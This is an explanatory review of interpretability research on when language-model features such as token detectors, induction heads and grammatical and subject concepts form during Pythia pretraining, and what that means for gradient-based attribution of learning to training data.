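# When language-model layers acquire concepts during pretraining, and what this means for tracing learning to data

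## Layers, checkpoints and gradients: the background

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. It learns to do this in pretraining. The network predicts each next word in a batch of text, a training algorithm slightly adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the correct words more probable, and the process repeats many times with new text. During pretraining, the model's layers begin to respond to recognisable properties of the text, such as a particular word, a plural subject, or a phrase repeated from a few lines earlier. These responses appear at different times and in different layers.

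Gradient-based attribution methods estimate which training texts a model is learning a given behaviour from. They use one or a few checkpoints, which are saved states of the model during pretraining, and often only some of its layers. Whether the estimate would differ at another checkpoint or layer depends partly on what the layers had learned by then.

### From token to prediction

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller word pieces (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Most later studies use the description of transformers given by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). An embedding table holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary. Each input token's vector is taken from this table and passes through a stack of layers,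 which are processing blocks that share the same design. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector after any layer is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities.

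Each layer has two components. Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token. The better one token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more the head attends to that earlier token, which means that it copies more of the information there to the later position. The other component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. In the Pythia models, on which most of the evidence about feature formation rests, both components take the same input, so that

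$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(x_\ell) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell)$$

where $x_\ell$ stands for the vectors that enter layer $\ell$. The vector that comes out for one token is the layer's activation for that token. In the older GPT-2 models the MLP comes after attention and its input already includes what attention has added. The difference has a consequence at the bottom of the stack, which Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, spell out: the first MLP in a Pythia model depends on the current token and nothing else. No feature that this MLP computes can reflect context.

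Elhage and colleagues also worked out what such a network can do at each depth without MLPs. With no layers, the model predicts from the current token alone, so it can at best match the frequencies of word pairs ("Barack" makes "Obama" likely). One attention layer lets it also use combinations of the current token with one earlier token. For example, "in" makes "mind" more likely if "keep" came earlier. With two layers, heads in the second can use the output of heads in the first, which makes more general rules possible. This analysis does not establish where a large model will learn particular features, but it gives a reason to expect simple features in lower layers and complex ones in higher layers.

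### One training step

Pretraining starts from random parameters. At each step the model predicts every next token in a batch. The loss measures how bad these predictions were, and is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the batch. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training algorithm then moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction to the gradient. In the simplest version, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t g_t$, where $\theta_t$ is the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which scales the move.

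Backpropagation computes gradients from the top layer down. It starts with the top layer's error signal, which is how the loss depends on that layer's output, and uses it to compute the error signal for the layer below, and so on. The error signal reaches a lower layer only through the layers above it, so a lower layer's gradient changes when the upper layers change, even if the lower layer itself stays the same.

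A batch gradient is an average over the texts in the batch, so each text contributes a share of the step, and attribution methods use this fact. But Pythia's developers trained it with Adam, an algorithm that adjusts each step using a running record of earlier gradients. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* that under such algorithms, the exact effect of one text also depends on earlier batches. They assume the simple update rule anyway because it lets them compute a separate effect for each text.

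### The Pythia suite

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one step of training. Studying when something formed requires many checkpoints, and until 2023 public model families came with few. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 154 for each model, while the next highest number among the suites it compared was 30. One checkpoint is from before training, ten are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are from every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so a full run covers roughly 300 billion. Models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same order, and the release includes tools that rebuild the exact contents of any batch. Researchers can therefore score the texts a model trained on around a given step, instead of a stand-in sample.

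| Model | Layers | Numbers in one activation | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 8 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 12 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 |

Each model is named for its number of parameters, in millions or billions. The suite now also includes a 14-million-parameter model, which *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses at all 154 checkpoints. Larger models do not always have more layers. The twelfth layer is the last in Pythia-160M, halfway up Pythia-410M and three quarters of the way up Pythia-1B, so a layer number means little without the model's name.

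Some properties of the suite limit what researchers can conclude from it. Because all sizes share one data order, a change that happens at the same step in every model could come from the data around that step. Researchers can check this with the PolyPythias, which are reruns of some of the smaller models with different starting parameters and data orders. Biderman and colleagues also trained a "deduplicated" version of each size on data from which they had removed near-copies. That data has only 207 billion tokens, so these models begin a second pass through it at about step 99,000, and a late checkpoint may have been trained on a given text twice. The models are also small and date from 2023, and it is still unclear how far patterns found in them hold for other architectures and datasets.

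### Features and their level

A single number in an activation rarely corresponds to anything one could name, but a direction in the space of activations often does. A feature is a direction along which the activation extends far when one recognisable property of the text is present, and hardly at all otherwise. Researchers find features by training a sparse dictionary, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions chosen from a large set. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary for several checkpoints at once.

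A low-level feature depends on particular tokens or on the token just before. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found one in Pythia-1B that responds to the word piece "-ans", as in "vans", wherever it occurs. A high-level feature responds to a grammatical role, a topic or a pattern across many wordings. The same model has one for plural nouns that denote people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Both examples come from the middle layer, so "low-level" does not mean "in a lower layer".

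Researchers have measured a feature's level in several ways. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) use token specificity. A token-level feature responds mostly to one token, such as "century", while a concept-level feature responds to a set of related tokens. For example, "authentication" and the code fragment "getRole()" both activate a feature for user authentication. They place features for variants of one word ("arrive", "arrives") in between, and suspect that features form a spectrum rather than two classes. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate each feature's complexity based on the ten passages that activated it most. The scale ran from 1 (a single word) through 3 (phrases, categories or sentence structures) to 5 (diverse contexts that share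 a theme). Bayazit and colleagues judged by hand where a feature stands in a grammatical hierarchy, from word pieces through individual words to classes of words, and acknowledge that such annotation is partly subjective.

Measures of how abstract a feature is can disagree. Bayazit and colleagues count a preposition detector among the more abstract features of the finished model. But prepositions are a short, closed list of words, so the rating scale of Ge and colleagues would plausibly give it a 2, the score for synonyms or words of one class. Previous-token features are also hard to classify. Ge and colleagues require that the token before the activating one be the same in more than 80% of the top examples, while the activating tokens vary. Such a feature responds to many different tokens, so token specificity would not class it as token-level, even though it only detects one particular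 word one position back. Two studies may therefore differ on when high-level features form only because they use different measures.

### Induction heads

Researchers know in detail how transformers copy one general pattern, a repeated sequence. In the string "a b c a b", the likely next token is "c", because "c" followed "b" earlier. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trace how a transformer makes this prediction. In a lower layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the running vector, so the vector at "c" also carries the information "preceded by b". In a higher layer, an induction head's query at the final "b" matches the key at "c" because of this added information. The head then attends to "c" and copies it forward, which raises its probability.

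*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised word pairs can't help. On ordinary text, the same heads make "sat on the mat" a more likely continuation of "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The rule works for any tokens, which makes it a high-level pattern in the sense above, even though it involves no meaning.

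There is strong evidence that induction heads depend on a lower layer. Olsson and colleagues never saw them form in one-layer models. They then changed the architecture so that each token's key could include the previous token's key, which replaces the previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models did show the jump in the use of context that otherwise accompanies induction heads. In a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters, Fittschen and colleagues found an induction head in the sixth layer that depended on components in at least three earlier layers. They scored each induction head by its average attention, in a repeated random sequence, to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence; chance is about 0.008. The head scored 0.70, but only 0.01 when they removed the two previous-token heads, in the second and fifth layers. Silencing the first layer's MLP also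 disabled it, because the previous-token heads rely on a constant signal from that MLP.

Induction heads form early and abruptly, which is why Pythia's closely spaced first checkpoints are so useful. Olsson and colleagues put the change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in their models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the step at which the heads begin to form depends on the batch size $B$ (in sequences) and the context size $C$ (in tokens), with no significant effect of model size:

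$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

With Pythia's batch size, this puts the change at about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens, between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. The first public checkpoint of OLMo, another open model family, comes after about 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late to show the change.

### What attribution asks, and the claims to test

Gradient-based attribution starts from a query text, the text whose prediction a researcher wants to trace back to training data. The question is roughly this: if the model, as it stood at this checkpoint, took one small training step on a certain training text, would it then predict the query text better, worse or about the same? When a step on the training text would also lower the loss on the query text, the pair gets a high influence score. Nothing in the question concerns the whole history of training. It is about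 the next small step from one particular state, and in practice often about the part of that step that falls in certain layers. (Nishida and colleagues use no query text, and instead measure how far a text's update moves the model towards its final parameters.)

The choice of layer and checkpoint matters because features differ by layer and form at different times. An attribution taken at one layer and one checkpoint therefore shows only part of what the model learns from its data. A text that contributed to a feature in another layer, or 50,000 steps earlier, could score near zero.

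There is decent evidence that features differ by layer, at least in fully trained models. Lad and colleagues deleted individual layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Intervening on the first layer severely damaged the predictions, while either intervention in the middle layers did little harm. They also found that attention heads in early layers attend more to the five preceding tokens than later heads do. Based on these results and earlier work by others, they hypothesised that processing happens in stages: the lowest layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, the next ones build increasingly abstract features, and the second half of the layers turns these into predictions. They warn that the stages overlap and have fuzzy boundaries. Their experiments also do not show the order in which layers learn. The evidence that lower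 layers finish learning before upper ones is mixed, and the chain does not depend on this claim.

A layer's attribution scores may not reflect the features that layer represents. Its gradient also depends on the error signal from the layers above, so scores from a lower layer may still reflect high-level features elsewhere in the model. Scores could also differ between layers or checkpoints simply because some of them respond more strongly to words that the training text and the query text share.

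## The order in which features form

To determine when a feature forms, researchers have to recognise it at more than one checkpoint. This is difficult because training can change both how strongly a model represents a property and the direction that represents it. Studies handle this differently, and some of their disagreements about timing seem to come from their methods rather than the models.

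### Dictionaries for one checkpoint and for several

The most common sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder. Researchers run a model on a large body of text, record the activation $x$ that one layer produces for each token, and fit the autoencoder to these activations. Its encoder computes one number per feature, and its decoder uses these numbers to rebuild the activation:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

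ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so $f_i$ is positive when feature $i$ is present and zero otherwise. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, written $d_i$ below, is the feature's direction. Fitting minimises a loss that Bayazit and colleagues give in its standard form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises active features, so that only a few of the many thousands are active for any one token, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by making all the $f_i$ tiny and all the directions long.

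The feature numbers in an autoencoder fitted at step 1,000 are unrelated to those in one fitted separately at step 10,000, so feature 300 in one need not correspond to feature 300 in the other. Xu and colleagues started each checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous checkpoint's, which let them follow a feature by its number. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) instead fits independent autoencoders and pairs features whose activations on the same 20,000 tokens have a correlation of at least 0.5.

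A crosscoder needs no matching. It has a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint $\theta$, but only one list of feature values. In the version that Ge and colleagues use,

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W^{\theta}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a^{\theta}(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{\theta}(x) = W^{\theta}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b^{\theta}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

where $a^{\theta}(x)$ is the activation for token $x$ at checkpoint $\theta$, and $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. The loss adds up the same two costs over all checkpoints:

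$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{\theta}\big\|a^{\theta}(x)-\hat{a}^{\theta}(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\theta}\sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\|d_i^{\theta}\|\big)$$

Bayazit and colleagues leave out $\Omega$ and penalise the product itself. Ge and colleagues choose an $\Omega$ that levels off, so a strongly active feature is penalised only slightly more than a moderately active one, and the penalty better approximates the number of active features. In both versions, a feature has one pattern of occurrence across the text but a different direction $d_i^{\theta}$ at each checkpoint, so it can strengthen, fade or rotate during training while keeping the same index.

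### What the decoder norm measures

A feature's decoder norm, $\|d_i^{\theta}\|$, is the length of its direction at one checkpoint. If the model does not yet represent plural nouns at step 500, adding a "plural noun" vector to the rebuilt activations would make them less accurate and increase the penalty, so fitting shrinks that vector to almost zero. At a later checkpoint, where the activations for plural nouns share a direction, a longer vector reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty. Plotting the norm against training steps therefore shows roughly when the feature appears and how strong it becomes.

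Ge and colleagues checked this with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. For each feature of a small crosscoder (6,144 features) on Pythia-160M, they trained one probe per checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the feature was active. A low error means that the activations separate the tokens on which the feature is active from the rest. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153. This is good evidence that the norm generally tracks a feature's strength, though the link must be much weaker for some features.

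The height of a feature's curve is arbitrary, as He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out*, because multiplying all its norms by a constant and dividing its values by the same constant leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Only the shape is meaningful, and it can depend on which checkpoints go into the fit. When they fitted a crosscoder to the rows of the output matrix, instead of to activations, using 32 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. Only 0.02% did when they left out the checkpoints before step 256. The norm also shows only that a feature is present, not that the model relies on it for its predictions.

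### The change around step 1,000

The most detailed timeline comes from Ge and colleagues, who fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M (layer 6) and Pythia-6.9B (layer 16). They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. Most features followed one of two patterns.

Initialisation features exist before any training. This is less strange than it sounds, because even a network with random parameters gives each vocabulary token its own embedding, so its activations already distinguish some tokens from others. The norms of these features drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then slowly decay. Emergent features are absent at first. Most begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at very different times afterwards, some after an abrupt rise and others after a slow one. (In the two lowest layers of Pythia-160M, most features are initialisation features.)

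Emergent features tend to last. Most had a norm above a small threshold at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later, so a typical emergent feature that forms at step 1,000 stays for nearly all the remaining training.

Feature directions also change at step 1,000. Ge and colleagues compared the direction of each emergent feature in Pythia-160M across checkpoints, and found that directions from before this step are nearly orthogonal to those from after it. The directions then rotate slowly, and the final ones still resemble those from soon after step 1,000. The change at step 1,000 may largely reflect that these features did not exist yet, rather than that the model moved existing features to new directions. Emergent features have very small norms before that step, and the direction of a vector close to zero may be mostly noise from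 the fit.

The turning point seems reliable for models of this kind. Ge and colleagues found it again in two reruns of Pythia-160M with different random seeds and in a Stanford-trained GPT-2 model. They also found it when they used a different body of text and when they used half as many checkpoints. The exact step is less certain, since Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000. The cause is also unclear. Pythia's learning rate rises from zero until step 1,430, so the schedule could be partly responsible. When He and colleagues halved this warm-up period in a model with 31 million parameters, the typical feature of the output matrix still peaked at the same checkpoint. This is some evidence against the schedule as the cause, but it comes from a different part of a much smaller model.

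The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when hardly any features are forming, so the model must be learning something else. Ge and colleagues suspected simple frequencies: how often each token occurs, and how often each token follows each other token. They compared the model's predicted distribution $P$ with the true distribution $Q$, which they estimated from 10 million tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

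$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This measure is zero when the two distributions are identical. It quickly fell to a low value for both single tokens and token pairs, while the training loss approached the lowest value a model could reach with these frequencies alone. Even a transformer with no layers can learn token-pair frequencies, so it makes sense that the middle layer has acquired few features by this point.

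Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found a similar order without using a dictionary. They compared the probabilities of Pythia models with those of an "∞-gram" model, which predicts each token from the longest preceding string that also occurs in the training data, in practice a short to medium-length one. The agreement rose early in pretraining, peaked, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, which tests factual questions, came after the peak, and Li and colleagues attribute it to better use of long contexts. Accuracy on SciQ, which tests multiple-choice science questions, improved before and after the peak. So local statistics seem to come first, but the model keeps learning longer strings well after it has learned token pairs, and there is no sharp boundary between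 learning statistics and learning features.

### From the previous token to the wider context

Among the emergent features, the order is less clear. Ge and colleagues searched the Pythia-6.9B crosscoder for three kinds of feature, using mechanical rules:

- Previous-token features formed at about steps 1,000 to 5,000.
- Induction features formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. To count, a feature had to be active on the second "A" of a sequence "A B … A B" but not on the first, in at least 20 instances among its 20 strongest passages.
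- Context-sensitive features formed over the same long period. They had to be active more than 4,000 times within their 20 strongest passages, but fewer than 2 million times in 100 million tokens overall.

This order fits the mechanism of induction, in which a previous-token head supplies the information that the induction head needs. The timing does not fit, however, because induction heads appear to form far earlier than step 10,000. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues estimates that they start forming at about step 390 in Pythia, and the range that Olsson and colleagues observed in their own models corresponds to about steps 1,200 to 2,400.

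Part of the gap may come from how crosscoders divide a feature's history. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three features that were active on long passages of repeated text and helped the model copy, but each existed only during its own stretch of training. From step 2,000 onwards, almost exactly one such feature was present at every checkpoint, and larger dictionaries cut the same history into more pieces. They call this feature splitting, and describe it as rare and mostly limited to features that are active in many contexts. If it also occurred in Pythia-6.9B, some of the "new" induction features at step 50,000 would be refined versions of older ones. The rule may also pick out specialised features that the model builds on top of working induction heads. Either way, the period from step 10,000 to step 100,000 is a poor estimate of when the model learns to copy.

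Ge and colleagues also tested the order more generally by comparing the complexity ratings of 100 random emergent features from Pythia-160M with the steps at which their decoder norms peaked. The correlation was 0.309 ($p = 0.002$). Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.48. A relationship probably exists, but it is weak, since complexity accounts for less than 10% of the variation in peak time.

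The true relationship could be somewhat stronger than this. A single language model gave all the ratings, and noisy ratings tend to lower a correlation. The sample also left out the initialisation features, which are mostly simple and present from the start. However, a feature can form well before it peaks. A complex feature that began at step 1,000 and kept growing until step 100,000 would count as late.

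### When features start to matter for grammar

A feature can be present for a long time before it affects any prediction. Bayazit and colleagues therefore dated features by their effect on one skill, subject-verb agreement. In a typical test item, "The octopi" should be followed by "have" rather than "has".

They chose their checkpoints by looking for periods of rapid change. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, with a smaller bend in the curve at 1 billion. The similarity between middle-layer activations changed over the same period. Their main crosscoder for this model covers checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. They count 2 million tokens per step, so these are steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000. They also fitted crosscoders to three checkpoints each from OLMo-1B (4, 33 and 3,048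 billion tokens) and BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model (6, 55 and 341 billion).

To measure how much a feature matters, they first define how strongly the model favours the wrong verb after a text $x$:

$$m(x) = \log p(t_{\mathrm{wrong}} \mid x) - \log p(t_{\mathrm{correct}} \mid x)$$

The indirect effect of feature $i$ is the change in $m$ when one sets the feature's value to zero and leaves everything else as it was:

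$$\mathrm{IE}_i = m\big(x \mid f_i = 0\big) - m(x)$$

It is positive if the model does worse without the feature. Removing every feature in turn would take too long, so they estimate the effect from gradients at several points between the feature's actual value and zero. The Relative Indirect Effect, or RelIE, is the share of a feature's total effect that falls at each checkpoint:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{(k)} = \frac{\big|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(k)}\big|}{\big|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(1)}\big| + \big|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(2)}\big| + \big|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(3)}\big|}$$

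A feature with the values (0, 0, 1) affects agreement only at the last checkpoint. Because the formula uses absolute values, it does not distinguish features that help from features that hurt, and because it gives shares, a feature with a tiny effect can have the same values as an important one. For this reason Bayazit and colleagues interpret only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. These are some of the results for Pythia-1B:

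| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| compound nouns, mostly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

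At 1 billion tokens, agreement depends heavily on detectors for particular words and word pieces, but later it depends more on detectors for grammatical classes. This shift continues after accuracy levels off at 4 billion tokens, so a model can keep replacing the features behind a skill while its test score stays the same. At 6 billion tokens, BLOOM-1B has a detector for main verbs that works only in English. By 341 billion, the features that matter for agreement overlap much more between languages, especially those written in the Latin alphabet.

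Bayazit and colleagues checked RelIE by setting important features to zero one at a time and measuring the damage at two checkpoints. On one agreement task in Pythia-1B, with checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, relative damage had a rank correlation of 0.934 with RelIE and 0.316 with relative decoder norms. The correlation with decoder norms was usually higher than that, and in a few comparisons on OLMo-1B it was slightly higher than the correlation with RelIE. The test is also somewhat biased towards RelIE, because it used the features with the largest indirect effects. Still, the results show that decoder norms can be a bad guide to which features a model uses early in training.

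The triplets cannot date these changes precisely. The preposition detector could have become important at any point in the 141,000 steps between the last two checkpoints. The results show that token detectors matter less for agreement, but not that they disappear from the model.

Ge and colleagues used denser checkpoints to trace how Pythia-160M learned subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where a phrase separates the subject from its verb. Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the intervening phrase or its end, and the most important features changed during training. One would expect this order if the model first learned to detect plural nouns and only later learned which one determines the verb's form.

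### Word forms before word meanings

In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (October 2026), Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues proposed a broader order in which models learn the forms of words before the words' meanings stabilize. They used Pythia models and OLMo 3, a newer open model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens.

For word forms, or morphology, they wrote 32 short prompts with a correct and an incorrect continuation. After "I love", for instance, they compared the probability of "books." with that of "book." The full stop is there to rule out continuations such as "book clubs", which would make the singular acceptable. For meaning, or semantics, they took the model's vector for each target word and computed its cosine similarity to the vector for the same word at the final checkpoint. The results were:

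| | Morphology begins to improve | Morphology levels off | Semantics begins to settle | Semantics levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | by about 100 million tokens | 1 to 10 billion | well after 1 billion | after 100 billion |
| OLMo 3 | before the first usable checkpoint | 10 to 100 billion | no clear date | about 2 trillion |

By the end, both Pythia and OLMo 3 gave the correct forms about 30 to 35 times the probability of the incorrect ones.

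The gap between morphology and semantics is large, but the study judges morphology by what the model predicts and semantics by whether a vector has reached its final direction. A vector can keep turning long after the model has learned what a word means. Xu and colleagues found that many features in Pythia-410M kept drifting after their meaning had become stable. A measure based on direction will therefore tend to give late dates for anything, including morphology. A fair comparison would need the same measure for both, such as testing at each checkpoint whether the model prefers continuations that make sense.

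Several of the morphology items also require very little grammar. "I am" is more common than "I are", so a model that has learned only token-pair frequencies would get that item right, and Pythia learns those frequencies first. All the models also wrongly favoured "my" over "mine" after "This book is", which Shirin Abkenar and colleagues attribute to how common "is my" is in the training data. The rise at 100 million tokens (about step 50) may therefore come mostly from learning frequencies.

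Measuring morphology by a model's outputs can also make the model seem to learn it later than it does. The last layer's activations may already contain the relevant information before the output matrix, which is still learning too, can turn it into the right prediction. He et al. show this for Pythia-6.9B. At step 512, a linear probe on the last layer's activations could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, yet the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. Replacing the output matrix with one from another intermediate checkpoint did not help, so the information here lay along a direction that none of these matrices used.

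The claim that simple word forms come early is well supported, since it agrees with both the token-pair results and the probes. Whether meaning comes much later depends on the choice of measure.

### Dictionaries fitted only to the last checkpoint

The same problem affects the timeline in *The Birth of Knowledge*, where Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) studied when Pythia-12B acquires features for academic subjects. They ran the model at 25 checkpoints on 26,074 exam questions and recorded the activation for the last token of each question. They fitted a sparse autoencoder with 512 features to the activations from the final checkpoint and applied it unchanged to those from all the earlier ones. A language model labelled each feature, and they kept the features whose labels were good predictors of which new questions would activate them.

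In the first 1,000 steps, fewer than 3% of the concepts were active. The share rose by 19 percentage points at step 5,000 and by another 17 or 18 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 32 points before step 30,000 and rose by 56 points before step 40,000. At the end it was above 99%. Subjects differed as well. Physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy showed some activity from the first steps, while history, biology, chemistry and business showed none until about step 10,000. (The match between features and subjects is sometimes loose. The closest feature for history has the label "Social Dynamics and Influence".)

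Slow rotation of feature directions during training could look like a sudden burst of new concepts, because this dictionary contains only the final directions. Its encoder computes a feature's value as the dot product $e_i \cdot a$ of a fixed vector $e_i$ and the activation $a$. If the model at step 5,000 already represented physics, but along a direction at right angles to the final one, the value would be close to zero and the feature would count as absent. At an angle of 60 degrees, the value would be half its normal size. Sawmya and colleagues allowed only one active feature per question, the one with the largest value, so a feature at half strength would often count as absent too because another feature had a larger value.

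There is good evidence that features do rotate this much. Xu and colleagues found drift, and Stecher and colleagues followed about 50 long-lasting features in each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. At step 1,000, the features already responded to much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were close to random relative to the final ones. When Stecher and colleagues put the step-1,000 directions into the finished Pythia-160M, the loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features altogether (0.90). A last-checkpoint dictionary fails when features have stable responses but unstable directions, as these did. The features were selected partly for being stable, so the average feature probably changes its responses more.

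The objection does not explain all of the data. If the features were only turning towards their final directions, the count should rise steadily, but it falls by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have reorganised its features or that training may have been temporarily less effective, but they tested neither idea. The very low count at the start could also have another cause. Li and colleagues found that activations collapse onto a few dominant directions during warm-up. If the activations for all the questions were nearly alike, the same few features would have the largest value for every question.

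It is also possible to measure a feature's development in a way that rotation does not affect. Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens in context that most strongly activate a feature at the final checkpoint, and asked how similar the model's activations for these tokens were to one another at each earlier checkpoint:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}\big(\mathcal{A}_i^{t}\big) - \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}\big(\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{random}}\big)$$

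Here $\mathcal{A}_i^{t}$ is the set of activations for those tokens at step $t$, $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{random}}$ is the same for random tokens, and $\overline{\mathrm{Sim}}$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs. If all the activations rotate together, the similarities between them stay the same. In Pythia-410M, token-level features scored high from the start, while concept-level features generally started lower and rose gradually. This supports the view that abstract features do take longer to form. The method still starts from the final model's features, so it misses any that existed early and then vanished.

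This, together with the late context-sensitive features in Ge and colleagues' crosscoder, which has a separate direction for every checkpoint, makes it likely that subject-level concepts develop after simple token features. But the dates in *The Birth of Knowledge* may be later than when the model first represented each concept. If a concept becomes active at step 40,000, the model represents it along roughly its final direction by then, but may have represented it along another direction long before. One could test this by training a new probe at each checkpoint to tell physics questions from history questions, as He and colleagues did for singular and plural subjects.

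## Whether lower layers settle before upper layers

According to the bottom-up hypothesis, a network's lower layers reach roughly their final state early in training, and the upper layers follow. This is intuitive because each layer takes the output of the layers below as its input. An upper layer that learns to use some property of that output has to relearn how to use it if the lower layers later represent it differently. If language models learn in this order, researchers tracing lower-layer features to training texts should focus on early checkpoints and could mostly ignore late ones.

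The idea that lower layers settle first goes back to work on image classifiers. In 2017, Maithra Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), which measures how similar two sets of activations are. They compared each layer during training with its final state and found that the layers converged broadly from the bottom up. They also proposed freezing lower layers partway through training to save computation. Whether lower layers also settle first in language models depends partly on what "settled" means.

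### Weights, activations and features

In the most literal sense, a layer has settled when its weights are close to their final values. But weights can change a lot without changing what the layer computes. For example, if training doubled all the weights that produce a head's queries and halved those that produce its keys, the head's attention would stay the same. There is also little evidence on how the weights in each layer change, and He and colleagues list measuring weight drift in every layer as future work.

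Researchers more often compare activations, usually with centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $A_c$ be a table of one layer's activations at checkpoint $c$, with one row per token and each column shifted to have a mean of zero, and let $A_C$ be the same table for the last checkpoint. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A_c, A_C) = \frac{\|A_c^{\top} A_C\|_F^2}{\|A_c^{\top} A_c\|_F\;\|A_C^{\top} A_C\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula is easier to understand in another form. The matrix $K_c = A_c A_c^{\top}$ lists the dot product of every pair of tokens, which says how alike their activations are, and CKA is the cosine similarity between $K_c$ and $K_C$. The score is 1 if every pair of tokens is as alike at checkpoint $c$ as at the end, up to a common scale.

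Rotation doesn't affect CKA, because rotating all the activations together leaves their dot products unchanged. This is useful because feature directions turn so much during training, but it makes CKA a more lenient test than comparing each activation vector directly with its final version. CKA also gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. A direction with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much, so a layer could score close to 1 while still acquiring rare features.

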